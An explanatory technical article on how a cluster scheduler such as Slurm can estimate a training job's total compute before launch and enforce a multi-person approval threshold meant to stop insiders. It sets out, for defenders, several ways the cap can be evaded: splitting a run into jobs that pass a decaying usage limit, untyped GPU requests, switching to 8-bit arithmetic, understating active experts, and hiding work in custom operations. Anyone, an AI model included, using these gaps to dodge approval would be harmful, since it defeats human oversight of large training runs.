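# Estimating a Training Job's Total Compute Before It Runs, to Check It Against an Approval Threshold

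## What does the scheduler have to decide, and what does it know when a job is submitted?

AI companies train their models on clusters of thousands of accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training. Many users share a cluster, and a program called a cluster scheduler assigns the accelerators. A user submits a job, which is a request for a number of accelerators for a period, and the scheduler keeps it in a queue until enough hardware is free, then starts it. Training a large model can take months. People often use the total number of operations, called the training compute, to judge how much scrutiny a model should get, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

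A developer might require several people to approve any training run by its staff that exceeds a set amount of compute, the approval threshold. A run is all the work that goes into training one model. It may span many jobs, but in the simple case it is a single job. The scheduler is a natural place to enforce the rule, since no large run can start without it. But it must then judge a job's total compute before the job starts. It can cap the accelerator time the job may take, or calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Or it can let the job start, measure its compute as it runs (metering), and stop it at a limit.

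Requiring several people to approve a very large training run, rather than one, is meant to guard against insiders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, possibly within an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize power. The dangers they describe include models with secret loyalties and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Someone who can start a very large training run alone already has some of the power this would take. Compute is a convenient trigger for review because, as Heim and Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), it can be estimated before training and calculated cheaply. They call it an imperfect proxy for risk, though, and would use it only as a first filter. The same caution applies inside a company, because they put the compute for fine-tuning, the further training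 of an existing model, at usually around 1% of what the original training took. An insider who tampers with a finished model could therefore stay far below any threshold meant for large runs.

### What the user hands over

In Slurm, for example, a scheduler common on research clusters, the user writes a batch script, a short text file that lists requests and then the commands to run. According to SchedMD's *sbatch*, the manual page for Slurm's submission command, the script receives a job ID once it reaches the controller, and the job may then wait in the queue before it gets any resources. That wait is the natural time for a compute check, because the request is on record and nothing has run.

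The script can be very short. A sample in the University of Waterloo's *Job submit commands with examples* requests one node (a single server), one K80 GPU and ten minutes, then runs a command that prints the GPU's name. A request for thousands of accelerators for a month can have the same form with larger numbers. The University of Chicago's *Command Line Options* lists more options, including the total number of GPUs, the number per node, and the minimum and maximum "walltime" (elapsed clock time). The University of Kansas' *SLURM Options* also describes a minimum number of nodes with an optional maximum. A script therefore need not give one definite size for the job, and a check on the most it could use must use the upper end of each range.

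The time limit is a binding cap on the allocation's total run time. The University of Bern's *Submitting Jobs* warns users that a job will time out if they request too little time. Even if everything else the user submits is wrong, the job can't hold its accelerators past that limit unless somebody extends it.

The last part of a job submission is the command, which for a training job typically starts a program and may point it to a configuration file with the model's number of layers, their width, the batch size and the number of training steps. Slurm launches the command without interpreting any of this. The resource request alone is not enough to tell whether 4,096 GPUs will train a language model, generate text with an existing one or sit idle. A developer can require every large job to include a configuration file that the scheduler can parse. This helps a good deal, but the file is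 still the user's own statement of what the program will do.

### FLOP, rates and hours

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is a count of FLOP. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second, and people confuse the two constantly. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with one NVIDIA A100, an older accelerator that can perform 312×10^12 FLOP/s: over a week it executes about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. (They assume, for simplicity, that it works at full speed throughout.)

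A GPU-hour is one GPU allocated for one hour, whether or not it is busy. Clusters usually track usage in GPU-hours, which measure how long GPUs are allocated rather than how much computation they do.

Converting hours to operations requires the accelerator's peak rate, the most FLOP/s it can reach according to its maker. This rate depends on the chip version, the number format and whether the model is sparse. NVIDIA lists 1,979×10^12 FLOP/s for the SXM version of the H100 in BF16, a 16-bit number format. That figure assumes sparsity, a hardware shortcut for models in which half the parameters in each small block are zero. The rate without sparsity is half as high, according to a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet, so the peak for training an ordinary dense model is about 989×10^12. The NVL version of the H100 is slower, at about 835×10^12, also in BF16 without sparsity. Moving from 16-bit to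 8-bit numbers (FP8) doubles the rate.

The cluster's operator knows which version of the chip is installed, but the training program sets the number format, and the resource request doesn't determine it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) treated 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least among publicly described company runs, and FP8 as promising. Where jobs with different formats share the same GPUs, they recommend using the peak rate of the smallest format as a conservative baseline, and acknowledge that this may overstate the total compute.

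No real training job reaches the peak. Model FLOP utilization (MFU), or utilization for short, is the share of the peak rate that goes into the operations the model's training requires. Erben and colleagues define it as the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) that the cluster processes per second, divided by the number it could process at peak. They give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. Part of the loss comes from waiting for data to move through memory, and part from calculations that have to happen in a fixed order. A GPU can therefore be busy for an entire hour and still have an MFU of 40%.

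### Two formulas and their inputs

There are two standard ways to turn these quantities into a total, and the European Commission (2025) sets out both in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The first works from the hardware:

C = N·L·H·U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of accelerators, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate of one accelerator in FLOP/s, and U the average utilization. If the number of accelerators changes during the job, C is the sum of the formula's results for each stretch. If the job mixes accelerator types, H becomes a weighted average.

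The second formula works from the model:

C ≈ 6·P·D

P is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token in a large dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters at a time, Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. D counts every token processed, including repeats. One model among the Commission's examples went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

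Both formulas are easy to evaluate, but some of their inputs are much more reliable than others before the job starts, so the source of each input matters for an approval rule.

| Input | Standing at submission | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (N) | Declared, then enforced through the allocation | 4,096 |
| Duration (L) | Upper limit declared and enforced; actual duration guessed | At most 2,592,000 seconds (30 days) |
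| Peak rate (H) | Looked up from the accelerator type; number format declared or guessed | 989×10^12 FLOP/s |
| Utilization (U) | Guessed | 40% |
| Parameters (P) | Declared, if there is a configuration file; not enforced | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | Declared as a plan; not enforced | 10 trillion |

Setting U to 100% and L to the full time limit in the first formula gives a ceiling estimate, the most compute that the allocation could deliver at the assumed number format. That format is the only input that a user could gain by misstating. The second formula gives a configuration estimate, which is usually much closer to the true total if the user describes the job honestly, but it depends entirely on that description. Erben and colleagues note the same asymmetry for planners, who can calculate 6·P·D before training begins, provided that training goes to plan, but must also guess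 the utilization to make a forecast from the hardware.

### A job close to the threshold

As an illustration, a developer might set its approval threshold at 5×10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the thresholds legislators have set. Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, as Erben and colleagues describe it, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider takes on extra duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, set its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also used 10^26, before President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

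Public thresholds like these can change. Article 51(3) provides for updates to the European one. The EU also amended the Act in May 2026, mainly to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). A developer that ties its own threshold to a legal one should take the number from the text in force. For scale, Erben and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

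A user submits a job requesting 4,096 H100s for 30 days to train a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The request comes to 2.95 million GPU-hours, or 1.06×10^10 GPU-seconds. At the H100's peak of 989×10^12 FLOP/s, the ceiling is about 1.05×10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the threshold. At 40% utilization, the total is 4.2×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The configuration estimate is 6 × 70×10^9 × 10×10^12, also 4.2×10^24 FLOP.

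The two estimates agree exactly because of the numbers chosen, which is no evidence that either is right. To process 10 trillion tokens in 30 days, the cluster must handle about 3.86 million tokens per second. At 6 × 70 billion operations per token, that requires 1.62×10^18 FLOP/s, or 40% of the cluster's combined peak of 4.05×10^18. The scheduler can therefore compute the utilization implied by the user's declared token count and time limit. A figure of 40% is ordinary, but 90% would mean that the job cannot finish as described, and 5% would mean that the user has requested far more hardware than the stated plan needs.

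If the job keeps all its accelerators for the full 30 days, the total depends on utilization as follows.

| Utilization | Total compute (FLOP) | Tokens the 70-billion-parameter model would process |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1×10^24 | 5 trillion |
| 40% | 4.2×10^24 | 10 trillion |
| 47.6% | 5.0×10^24 | 11.9 trillion |
| 60% | 6.3×10^24 | 15 trillion |
| 100% (ceiling) | 1.05×10^25 | 25 trillion |

The job crosses the threshold only if utilization (U) exceeds about 48%. That is well within the 20% to 60% range, so the hardware formula can't show whether the job needs approval without a better estimate of U. There is no official value for U. The Commission assumes 50% in its two hardware-based examples, which start from published GPU-hours for models that had already been trained. Assuming 50% here gives a total of 5.25×10^24, which is above the threshold. The developer's conclusion would then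 depend on which of two reasonable round numbers they chose for U.

High utilization alone would not take the job over the threshold. If the cluster reaches 50% and the user keeps to the plan, the job ends on day 24 after 10 trillion tokens, and the total is still 4.2×10^24. To cross the threshold, the model would have to train on more than about 11.9 trillion tokens, 19% more than declared. Whether this job needs approval therefore depends less on hardware speed than on whether anything holds the user to the declared token count, and in an ordinary submission nothing does. This gap is minor for most users, since a run that exceeds its plan by a fifth probably has an innocent explanation. It matters more with the insider the rule is meant to stop, who can write any token count into the configuration file and has six spare days on the allocation in which to exceed it.

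## What can a cap on GPU-hours guarantee before the job starts?

The scheduler can enforce a job's accelerator count and time limit, but not a token count. Multiplying the accelerator count by the time limit gives the most GPU-hours the job can use. This is the only figure that a scheduler can both compute at submission and enforce afterwards.

Multiplying that product by the peak rate gives the ceiling estimate, N·L·H, with L set to the full time limit. To set a cap, the developer divides the threshold, 5×10^24 FLOP, by the peak rate, 989×10^12 FLOP/s, which gives 5.06×10^9 GPU-seconds, or about 1.4 million H100-hours. A job limited to fewer hours than this can't cross the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, whatever the user wrote in the configuration file. The request for the example job is 2.95 million H100-hours, so it goes to the approvers.

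The developer could assume 40% utilization instead. The cap would then be 3.5 million H100-hours, and the example job would pass. But this cap guarantees much less, because it depends on a forecast of utilization. A job that used all 3.5 million hours at 60% utilization would reach 7.5×10^24 FLOP, 50% above the threshold.

### Slurm's arithmetic

Slurm can enforce a cap on GPU-hours with its existing settings. It measures use in TRES-minutes. A TRES, or trackable resource, is anything whose use Slurm can record or limit, according to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*. A job that holds ten GPUs for an hour uses 600 GPU-minutes. Slurm does not track GPUs by default, according to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual page for the main configuration file. Administrators have to turn on GPU tracking, and they also have to turn on enforcement before the limits take effect.

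MaxTRESMinsPerJob is the limit for a single job. Slurm enforces it in *acct_policy.c* (Jette, 2008), which multiplies the job's time limit in minutes by its number of GPUs and compares the result with the cap. The threshold of 5×10^24 FLOP equals about 84.3 million H100-minutes at peak throughput. The example job requests 43,200 minutes on 4,096 GPUs, or 176.9 million GPU-minutes, so Slurm leaves it in the queue if the cap is set at the threshold. To start with the same 4,096 GPUs, it would need a time limit of at most about 14 days.

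Users gain nothing by omitting the time limit, because Slurm substitutes another value, such as the default for the partition (the set of nodes the job will run on). Administrators can also install SchedMD's *require_timelimit* plugin, which rejects jobs submitted without a time limit.

A limit on each job does not cap what several jobs use together. In *Setting QoS with slurm 24.05.7*, a thread on the Slurm users' mailing list, Begou (2025) calculated that one value of MaxTRESMinsPerJob allowed a job to use the full cluster for 6 hours or half of it for 12. Begou then asked how to stop the same user from running two of the half-cluster jobs at once.

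GrpTRESRunMins limits the total minutes that a group's running jobs may still consume, counting each job at its remaining time limit. The group can be a user, an account with everyone under it, or all jobs in one service class. Moab, another cluster scheduler, has an equivalent limit. Adaptive Computing's *Usage Limits/Throttling Policies* gives the example of a 4-processor job with one hour left and a 2-processor job with six hours left, which add up to 16 processor-hours. The sum falls as the jobs run. Since finished jobs drop out of it, a user who runs Begou's two jobs one after the other stays within the limit.

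GrpTRESMins includes the past as well. It caps the total minutes of a group's past, present and future jobs. When Slurm checks this limit before a launch, it holds the new job if

R + A > G − U

A new job waits if R + A exceeds G − U, where R is the job's GPU count multiplied by its time limit in minutes, A is the GPU-minutes that running jobs may still use, G is the group's limit, and U is its recorded use so far. Suppose a group has used 30 million of its 84.3 million GPU-minutes, leaving 54.3 million. It also has a job running on 1,024 GPUs with ten days left, which may use another 14.7 million. A request for 2,048 GPUs for 14 days adds 41.3 million, bringing the total to 56.0 million, so the new job waits. If the user cuts the request to 13 days, it can start.

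As a job runs, its minutes move from A to U. Slurm updates the recorded total while the job is running, as a user found in the thread that Nielsen (2023) replied to in *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins*. The user had expected the total to change only when a job finished.

### The "safe" setting

Slurm applies the GrpTRESMins inequality only if an administrator has turned on the "safe" setting. Otherwise, according to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, Slurm launches jobs as long as the group's use is below the limit, and kills them when it reaches the limit. A group with a single GPU-minute left could start a 30-day job. With "safe" on, a job starts only if it can run for its entire time limit within the cap. SchedMD describes the per-job limit in the same way, but Jette's code checks a single job against that limit before launch whether or not "safe" is on.

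The setting also stops Slurm from killing a running job for exceeding these limits, even if an administrator lowers them. Only the job's own time limit still applies. Approvers who change their minds have to cancel the job, and anyone who can extend its time limit can undo the guarantee. Slurm also skips any limit that an administrator has overridden for a particular job. A rule meant to stop insiders therefore has to require several people's consent for these administrative changes too, or one administrator can start the run alone.

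By default, a Slurm job that exceeds a limit waits in the queue. Mevik (2019), in *Checking RawUsage against GrpTRESMins*, told an administrator that the "safe" setting prevents a job from starting but not from being submitted, and suggested a submission plugin, a short script that can reject the job. Slurm's DenyOnLimit flag also rejects such jobs at submission. For an approval rule, waiting is probably better, because the request stays on record while the approvers review it.

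They then need a way to release it. In *Bank Account Allocations, and Node-Based Accounting*, a support ticket about research budgets, SchedMD's staff suggest raising a project's maximum each time it receives more funds. Approvers could raise a group's limit in the same way, but this might also release the group's other waiting jobs. A narrower method is to move the approved job into a separate quality of service (QOS), a service class with its own limits. A QOS limit takes precedence over a user limit, so a higher cap there would replace the ordinary one for that job. Ordinary users must then have no access to that QOS.

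Kubernetes, which many AI clusters use instead of Slurm, has no built-in limit on GPU-hours. A ResourceQuota caps the number of GPUs that one team's section of the cluster may request at once, and the Kueue add-on queues jobs until such a quota has room. The activeDeadlineSeconds setting ends a job after a fixed time, but the clock restarts if someone suspends and resumes the job. A developer could write an admission rule that multiplies a job's GPU count by its deadline and rejects the job if the result is too high, but would have to build a running total across jobs separately.

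### Configurations in which the cap doesn't hold

Slurm keeps usage records partly to share the cluster fairly, so it gradually discounts old usage. By default, the recorded total halves every seven days, according to SchedMD. This undermines GrpTRESMins as a limit on a training run. A group that keeps 4,096 GPUs allocated without a break adds 98,304 GPU-hours a day, but its recorded usage levels off at 98,304 × 7 / ln 2, or about 0.99 million GPU-hours, and never reaches the cap of 1.4 million. A user could therefore split the example job into ten three-day jobs, each resuming from the last checkpoint (a saved state of the model). Each job would pass the group limit, and together they would use 2.95 million GPU-hours.

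Administrators can stop the decay by setting the half-life to zero. SchedMD then tells them to choose an interval, from a day to a year, after which usage resets to zero. But a run that straddles the reset date can use the full budget twice. Better HPC tells sites setting up the allocation tool Keystone to turn off both the decay and the reset, and warns that this may affect how the cluster shares time among users. For an approval cap, the NoDecay flag is probably better, because it stops the decay of GrpTRESMins for a single QOS and leaves the rest of the cluster's priorities unchanged. Administrators should also check the QOS's usage factor, which scales the minutes Slurm records. With a factor of 0.5, Slurm counts half of a job's time, and with a factor of 0 it counts none.

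Slurm doesn't apply a cap on a particular type of GPU when a user requests GPUs without naming a type, even if it then allocates the capped type. In SchedMD's example, a user limited to one Tesla GPU requests two generic GPUs and may receive two Teslas. SchedMD calls this a design limitation. The one remedy it offers is a submission plugin that forces users to name a type, and the manual includes a short script for this.

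A cap on generic GPUs avoids the problem because it counts allocated GPUs of every type. On a mixed cluster, though, the same cap on hours applies to fast and slow GPUs, so the developer would have to set it as if every GPU were the fastest type. Giving each type its own partition, with its own cap on generic GPUs, would be more precise.

### Other chips and 8-bit arithmetic

The 1.4 million GPU-hour figure holds only for the SXM version of the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The table shows the same cap applied to other hardware, including NVIDIA's B200, a later chip with a 16-bit peak of about 2,250×10^12 FLOP/s.

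| Accelerator and number format | Peak rate (10^12 FLOP/s) | Most compute in 1.4 million GPU-hours (FLOP) | GPU-hours that reach 5×10^24 FLOP at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 1.6×10^24 | 4.5 million |
| H100 NVL, 16-bit | 835 | 4.2×10^24 | 1.7 million |
| H100 SXM, 16-bit | 989 | 5.0×10^24 | 1.4 million |
| H100 SXM, 8-bit | 1,979 | 1.0×10^25 | 0.70 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 1.1×10^25 | 0.62 million |
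| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 2.3×10^25 | 0.31 million |

If a developer replaced its H100s with B200s and left the cap unchanged, a job could use more than twice as much compute without approval. The operator can easily avoid this error because it knows when new chips arrive. The number format is harder to account for, because the training program sets it and can do so after the scheduler has accepted the job. On the H100, switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the example job's ceiling to 2.1×10^25 FLOP, more than four times the threshold.

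To keep the guarantee, the developer has to assume the job will use the fastest format in which someone could usefully train a model, as Erben and colleagues recommend for GPUs that run jobs in several formats. On the H100 that format is 8-bit, which gives a cap of 0.70 million GPU-hours. The B200 also supports 4-bit arithmetic, at twice its 8-bit rate. Whether the cap should allow for 4-bit training depends partly on a judgement about how well it works, which may change during the life of the cluster.

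Slurm can do the conversion itself through its "billing" resource, a weighted sum of the other resources. If each GPU's weight is its peak rate in units of 10^12 FLOP/s (312 for an A100, 989 for an H100) and every other weight is zero, one billing-minute represents 6×10^13 FLOP. The approval threshold is then 8.3×10^10 billing-minutes on any mixture of chips, and the example job requests 1.75×10^11. Whole-number weights are convenient because Slurm stores a job's billing value as an integer.

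Massimo (2025) reported on the Slurm users' list that Slurm rejected a setting meant to give H100s twice the weight of L40S GPUs. The entry had an equals sign before the GPU type, where SchedMD's examples have a colon. Administrators also need to set a weight for generic GPUs, since SchedMD warns that the weight for a named type doesn't apply to them.

### How many harmless jobs would the ceiling flag?

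At 40% utilization, a 16-bit job needs 3.5 million H100-hours to cross the threshold, but the ceiling flags every job above 1.4 million. Honest jobs between those two figures are false alarms. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their jobs, so any estimate of how common these false alarms are must rely on assumptions.

On most clusters, small jobs far outnumber large ones. Suppose that doubling the size of a job halves the number of jobs at least that large. Then 60% of the flagged jobs would be false alarms, meaning that they would not cross the threshold. That share rises to 80% if the developer sets the ceiling for 8-bit arithmetic while its staff all train in 16-bit. If doubling the size instead leaves a quarter as many jobs, the shares of false alarms are 84% and 96%, respectively. Most flags would probably be false alarms, but the exact share is very uncertain.

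The number of flags is easier to bound. A cluster of 20,000 H100s supplies about 175 million GPU-hours a year. If it ran only jobs just over the cap, it could complete about 125 a year at the 16-bit ceiling or 250 at the 8-bit one, which means two to five reviews a week in the worst case. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could produce five times as many. Ordinary jobs fall far below the cap. For example, a week-long job on 100 GPUs uses 16,800 GPU-hours, about 1% of the cap at the 16-bit ceiling.

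This bound assumes that jobs use all the time they request, and many will not. A user who requests 30 days out of habit will exceed the 16-bit ceiling with as few as 1,951 GPUs, even for an afternoon's test. The user can fix this without anyone's approval by requesting less time. A one-day limit on 2,048 GPUs comes to 49,152 GPU-hours, or 3.5% of the cap.

The main argument for accepting the false alarms is that missing a run defeats the purpose of the rule, while a needless flag takes some of the approvers' time and perhaps delays the job, during which the cluster can run other jobs. The ceiling also holds if an insider lies about the model or the data. Approvers can read a flagged job's configuration file and clear it quickly if the plan is plausible and well below the threshold.

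However, people who approve harmless requests all week may stop reading them, and would then approve a dishonest request along with the rest. This seems unlikely with two reviews a week, but it might happen with twenty. The ceiling therefore works best where the threshold is high compared with the developer's everyday jobs. If the developer regularly requests more than 1.4 million GPU-hours for routine training runs, the ceiling will flag nearly all of them, and the developer will need a closer estimate to tell them apart.

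## How accurately can total compute be calculated from the model configuration?

For a large dense model that trains on sequences of a few thousand tokens, 6·P·D usually comes within about 10% of a detailed operation count. The formula doesn't depend on the number format, because an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Larger errors come from misreading the model's design and from jobs that run differently from what their configuration files describe.

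### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies its inputs X, a matrix with one row for each of D tokens, by its a × b parameter matrix W to produce outputs Y = XW. For each token, the layer multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum. The forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, therefore takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2·D·a·b FLOP for the layer.

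The backward pass calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It starts from G, the gradient of the error with respect to Y (how much the error changes with each output), and computes two products. XᵀG is the gradient for the layer's parameters, and GWᵀ is the gradient for its inputs, which is used in the previous layer's backward pass. Each product takes 2·D·a·b FLOP, the same as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token and the layer's total is 6·D·a·b. Since a·b is the layer's number of parameters, the sum over all layers is 6·P·D.

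The online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* gives this derivation in its chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. The approximation goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). That paper also writes D as the batch size (the tokens in one training step) multiplied by the number of steps, which is convenient for a scheduler because configuration files usually list both.

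### Attention and long sequences

The formula leaves out part of the cost of attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the same sequence. Attention multiplies token vectors by each other as well as by parameters, so its cost per token grows with the length of the sequence. For a model with n layers of width w and sequences of T tokens, the extra training cost per token is

12·n·w·T

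if the program relates every token to every other. A language model predicts each token from earlier ones only, so an efficient program can skip half of these pairs, which leaves 6·n·w·T. Conventions differ. According to MaxText's *Performance metrics*, the documentation of an open-source training program from Google, MaxText used to count all the pairs and now counts half.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model in the example has the same shape as Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers of width 8,192, and trains on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Its parameters account for 4.17×10^11 FLOP per token, slightly less than 6·P because the table that turns tokens into vectors involves no multiplication. Attention adds 0.32×10^11, or twice that if all pairs of tokens are counted. NVIDIA's figure for Llama 3 70B is 3.94×10^15 FLOP per sequence, or 4.81×10^11 per token at this length, which matches the total with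 all pairs counted.

| Count for the example (10 trillion tokens) | Total (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6·P·D alone | 4.2×10^24 | 84% |
| With attention, half the pairs | 4.5×10^24 | 90% |
| With attention, all the pairs | 4.8×10^24 | 96% |
| Half the pairs, sequences of 131,072 tokens | 9.3×10^24 | 186% |

At 8,192 tokens the job stays below the threshold, but with much less room than 6·P·D alone would give. An approval rule should therefore specify how to count attention. Counting half the token pairs is closer to the work that an efficient program does. At 131,072 tokens, attention takes more compute than all the parameters, and a job with the same P and D uses nearly twice the threshold. A service should therefore check the sequence length before applying 6·P·D.

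According to Kaplan and colleagues, attention is negligible when the model's width is much larger than one twelfth of the sequence length. A footnote in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses the number of parameters instead of the width. This looks like a mistake, and it makes the test useless because practically every language model passes. At a sequence length of 131,072 tokens, the example model fails the original test because its width of 8,192 is less than one twelfth of that length (10,923), but it passes the Commission's version by a factor of more than six million.

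Attention also accounts for a larger share of the operations in narrow models. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which counts every matrix operation separately, puts that share at 18.8% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 26.5% for one with 130 million, both at 4,096 tokens. Models that small are very unlikely to come near the approval threshold.

Erben and colleagues checked the simple formula on Llama 3.1 405B. It gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06×10^25 from a more detailed calculation. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. According to Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 405B has 126 layers of width 16,384, and Meta used about 800 billion tokens, roughly 5% of the total, to extend its sequences from 8,192 tokens to 131,072. If all of those tokens were in full-length sequences, attention with half the pairs adds 1.3×10^24 FLOP for them, almost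 half of attention's total compute, and 1.5×10^24 for the other 95%. Adding both to the simple formula's result gives 4.07×10^25.

This is reassuring about the formula, but both figures are calculated rather than measured. Meta also blocked attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence, so the number of token pairs that required computation depends on document lengths, which a configuration file doesn't normally list.

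### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters (experts) and sends each token through only a few of them, so P counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula gives 4.1×10^25 FLOP, about 31 times too high.

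Suppose the user in the example switches to a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Every token uses the same 16 billion. The other 384 billion are split among experts, 64 per layer, and each token uses four per layer. The active count is 16 + 384 × 4/64 = 40 billion, so 10 trillion tokens take 2.4×10^24 FLOP before counting attention, about half the threshold. Using the total parameter count instead would give 2.4×10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the threshold and more than twice the job's 16-bit ceiling.

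That mistake would at least send the job to the approvers. An active count that is too low is more dangerous because a job above the threshold could skip approval. If the user raises the number of experts per token from four to twelve, the model still has 400 billion parameters, but 88 billion are active and the total rises to 5.3×10^24, above the threshold. The service therefore has to calculate the active count from the routing settings rather than copy it from a description of the model. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) reports similar errors in NVIDIA production jobs, where the training software overstated a mixture-of-experts model's operations about threefold.

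### Frozen parameters and repeated work

Developers sometimes train part of a model and freeze the rest, for example to add image input to a finished language model. Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP per token for a frozen parameter instead of 6, because the program doesn't compute a gradient for the parameter itself but still passes gradients back through the frozen layer to earlier layers. If none of those earlier layers is training either, the program can skip that step too, and the count falls to 2. At 4 FLOP, freezing nearly all of the 70-billion-parameter model would cut the example from 4.2×10^24 to about 2.8×10^24 FLOP. A service that ignores freezing will overestimate compute, which is safer than underestimating it.

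Recomputation increases total compute. The backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass (activations), and storing them all takes a lot of memory. How To Scale Your Model gives 84 terabytes for a 64-layer model of width 8,192 with 4 million tokens per batch. Many programs therefore discard some activations and compute them again when needed. Engineers call this gradient checkpointing, which is unrelated to the checkpoints from which a job resumes. Repeating the whole forward pass raises compute to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, and raises the total for the example with attention to 6.0×10^24 FLOP. Partial recomputation adds less, which the open-source training library Oumi estimates at 73% of the forward pass, plus attention.

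Counting recomputation could therefore change whether the example needs approval. The Commission lets providers leave it out. That seems right for an internal rule too, since recomputation saves memory but doesn't train the model any further. But the accelerators may then do up to a third more arithmetic than the configuration estimate, which matters if someone later compares the two.

### Runs with several phases

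If a run has several phases, the service has to calculate the compute for each one separately and add the results, because the sequence length, batch size or set of trainable parameters may change between phases. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on a schedule of 1.2 million steps, starting with 4 million tokens per batch and doubling the batch after 252 million tokens and again after 2.87 trillion. A calculation that follows those changes gives about 16 trillion tokens, close to the 15.6 trillion implied by the 3.8×10^25 FLOP total. Using only the first batch size gives 4.8 trillion tokens, which would miss about two thirds of the compute.

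Later phases may also need a different factor. In direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the program also runs a frozen reference model, so Erben and colleagues count 8 FLOP per parameter per token. For Tülu 405B, this phase covered 150 million tokens and took about 5×10^20 FLOP, which is negligible here. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training text, can take far more compute.

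### Getting the number automatically

The simplest method is to read the configuration. A launch command in NVIDIA's documentation sets the model name, the batch size per device, the maximum sequence length and the number of steps. If each device handles its own share of the batch, multiplying the last three by the number of devices gives D, the number of training tokens. In the example, a batch of 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens contains 16.8 million tokens, so training on 10 trillion tokens takes about 596,000 steps.

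The service can calculate the parameter count P from the shapes of the layers. Each of the 80 layers in Llama 3 70B has about 856 million parameters, and the input and output vocabulary tables add 2.1 billion, for a total of 70.5 billion. Calculating P is safer than trusting a model name that ends in "70b", since a user can give any model that name.

Reading a configuration takes almost no time and no accelerators. But the service needs a formula for every design that the staff use, and it should send any design without one to the approvers. It also has to combine the configuration file with the user's command-line options, or it will calculate the total for a different model from the one the job will train.

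If the service traces the program, it doesn't need a separate formula for each model design. *FlopCounterMode*, a tool in the widely used PyTorch training framework, intercepts each operation and calculates its FLOP from the shapes of its inputs. The service runs it on one training step and multiplies by the number of steps. This requires working code from the user and a sample batch. It probably doesn't require the cluster, because PyTorch's tests for the counter, in *test_flop_counter.py*, import a mode that simulates arrays with shapes but no contents.

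The counter's main weakness is that it counts an operation without a formula as zero, unless the operation breaks down into others that have one. Fast training programs often contain custom code for attention or for experts, so the count for an honest job can be too low, and an insider could hide arithmetic in a custom operation. For standard attention, the count is too high. According to the source code of PyTorch's *flop counter*, the formula includes all token pairs, and its backward-pass part also counts recomputing the attention scores. The counter would give at least 4.8×10^24 FLOP for the example.

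Differences in how operations are counted can cause a twofold error. In *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user noticed that an early version counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. The user doubled the results to correct this. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how that research group compiles its database of AI models, counts the pair as two operations, as chip makers do when they report peak rates. A service that counted the pair as one would calculate about half the example's true total, which is well below the threshold.

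DeepSpeed, a training library from Microsoft, has a similar profiler that users can turn on in the configuration file without changing code. It measures a step of a job that is already running, so it would suit a short trial job before the main request.

The remaining option is to use a compiler's estimate. Google's framework JAX can compile a whole training step before running it, using only the shapes and number types of the inputs, and then report an estimate of the step's FLOP. MaxText's *Features and diagnostics* describes a script that compiles the step without the full cluster, although compiling a GPU job requires one server with the same type of GPU.

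JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation* warns that the compiler's cost analysis is not a "reliably programmable API". It may return nothing on some systems, and its output may change from one day to the next. This is a serious problem for an approval rule, because a job near the threshold could pass and then fail when checked again. The compiler's count also includes recomputation and, according to MaxText, may be inaccurate for custom code.

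One advantage of compiling in advance is that MaxText can save the compiled step for the job to load later, and the job stops with an error if its model size, batch size or sequence length differs from the compiled one. If the developer made sure that jobs ran only the compiled step that the service had examined, users couldn't change the compute per step, but they could still change the number of steps.

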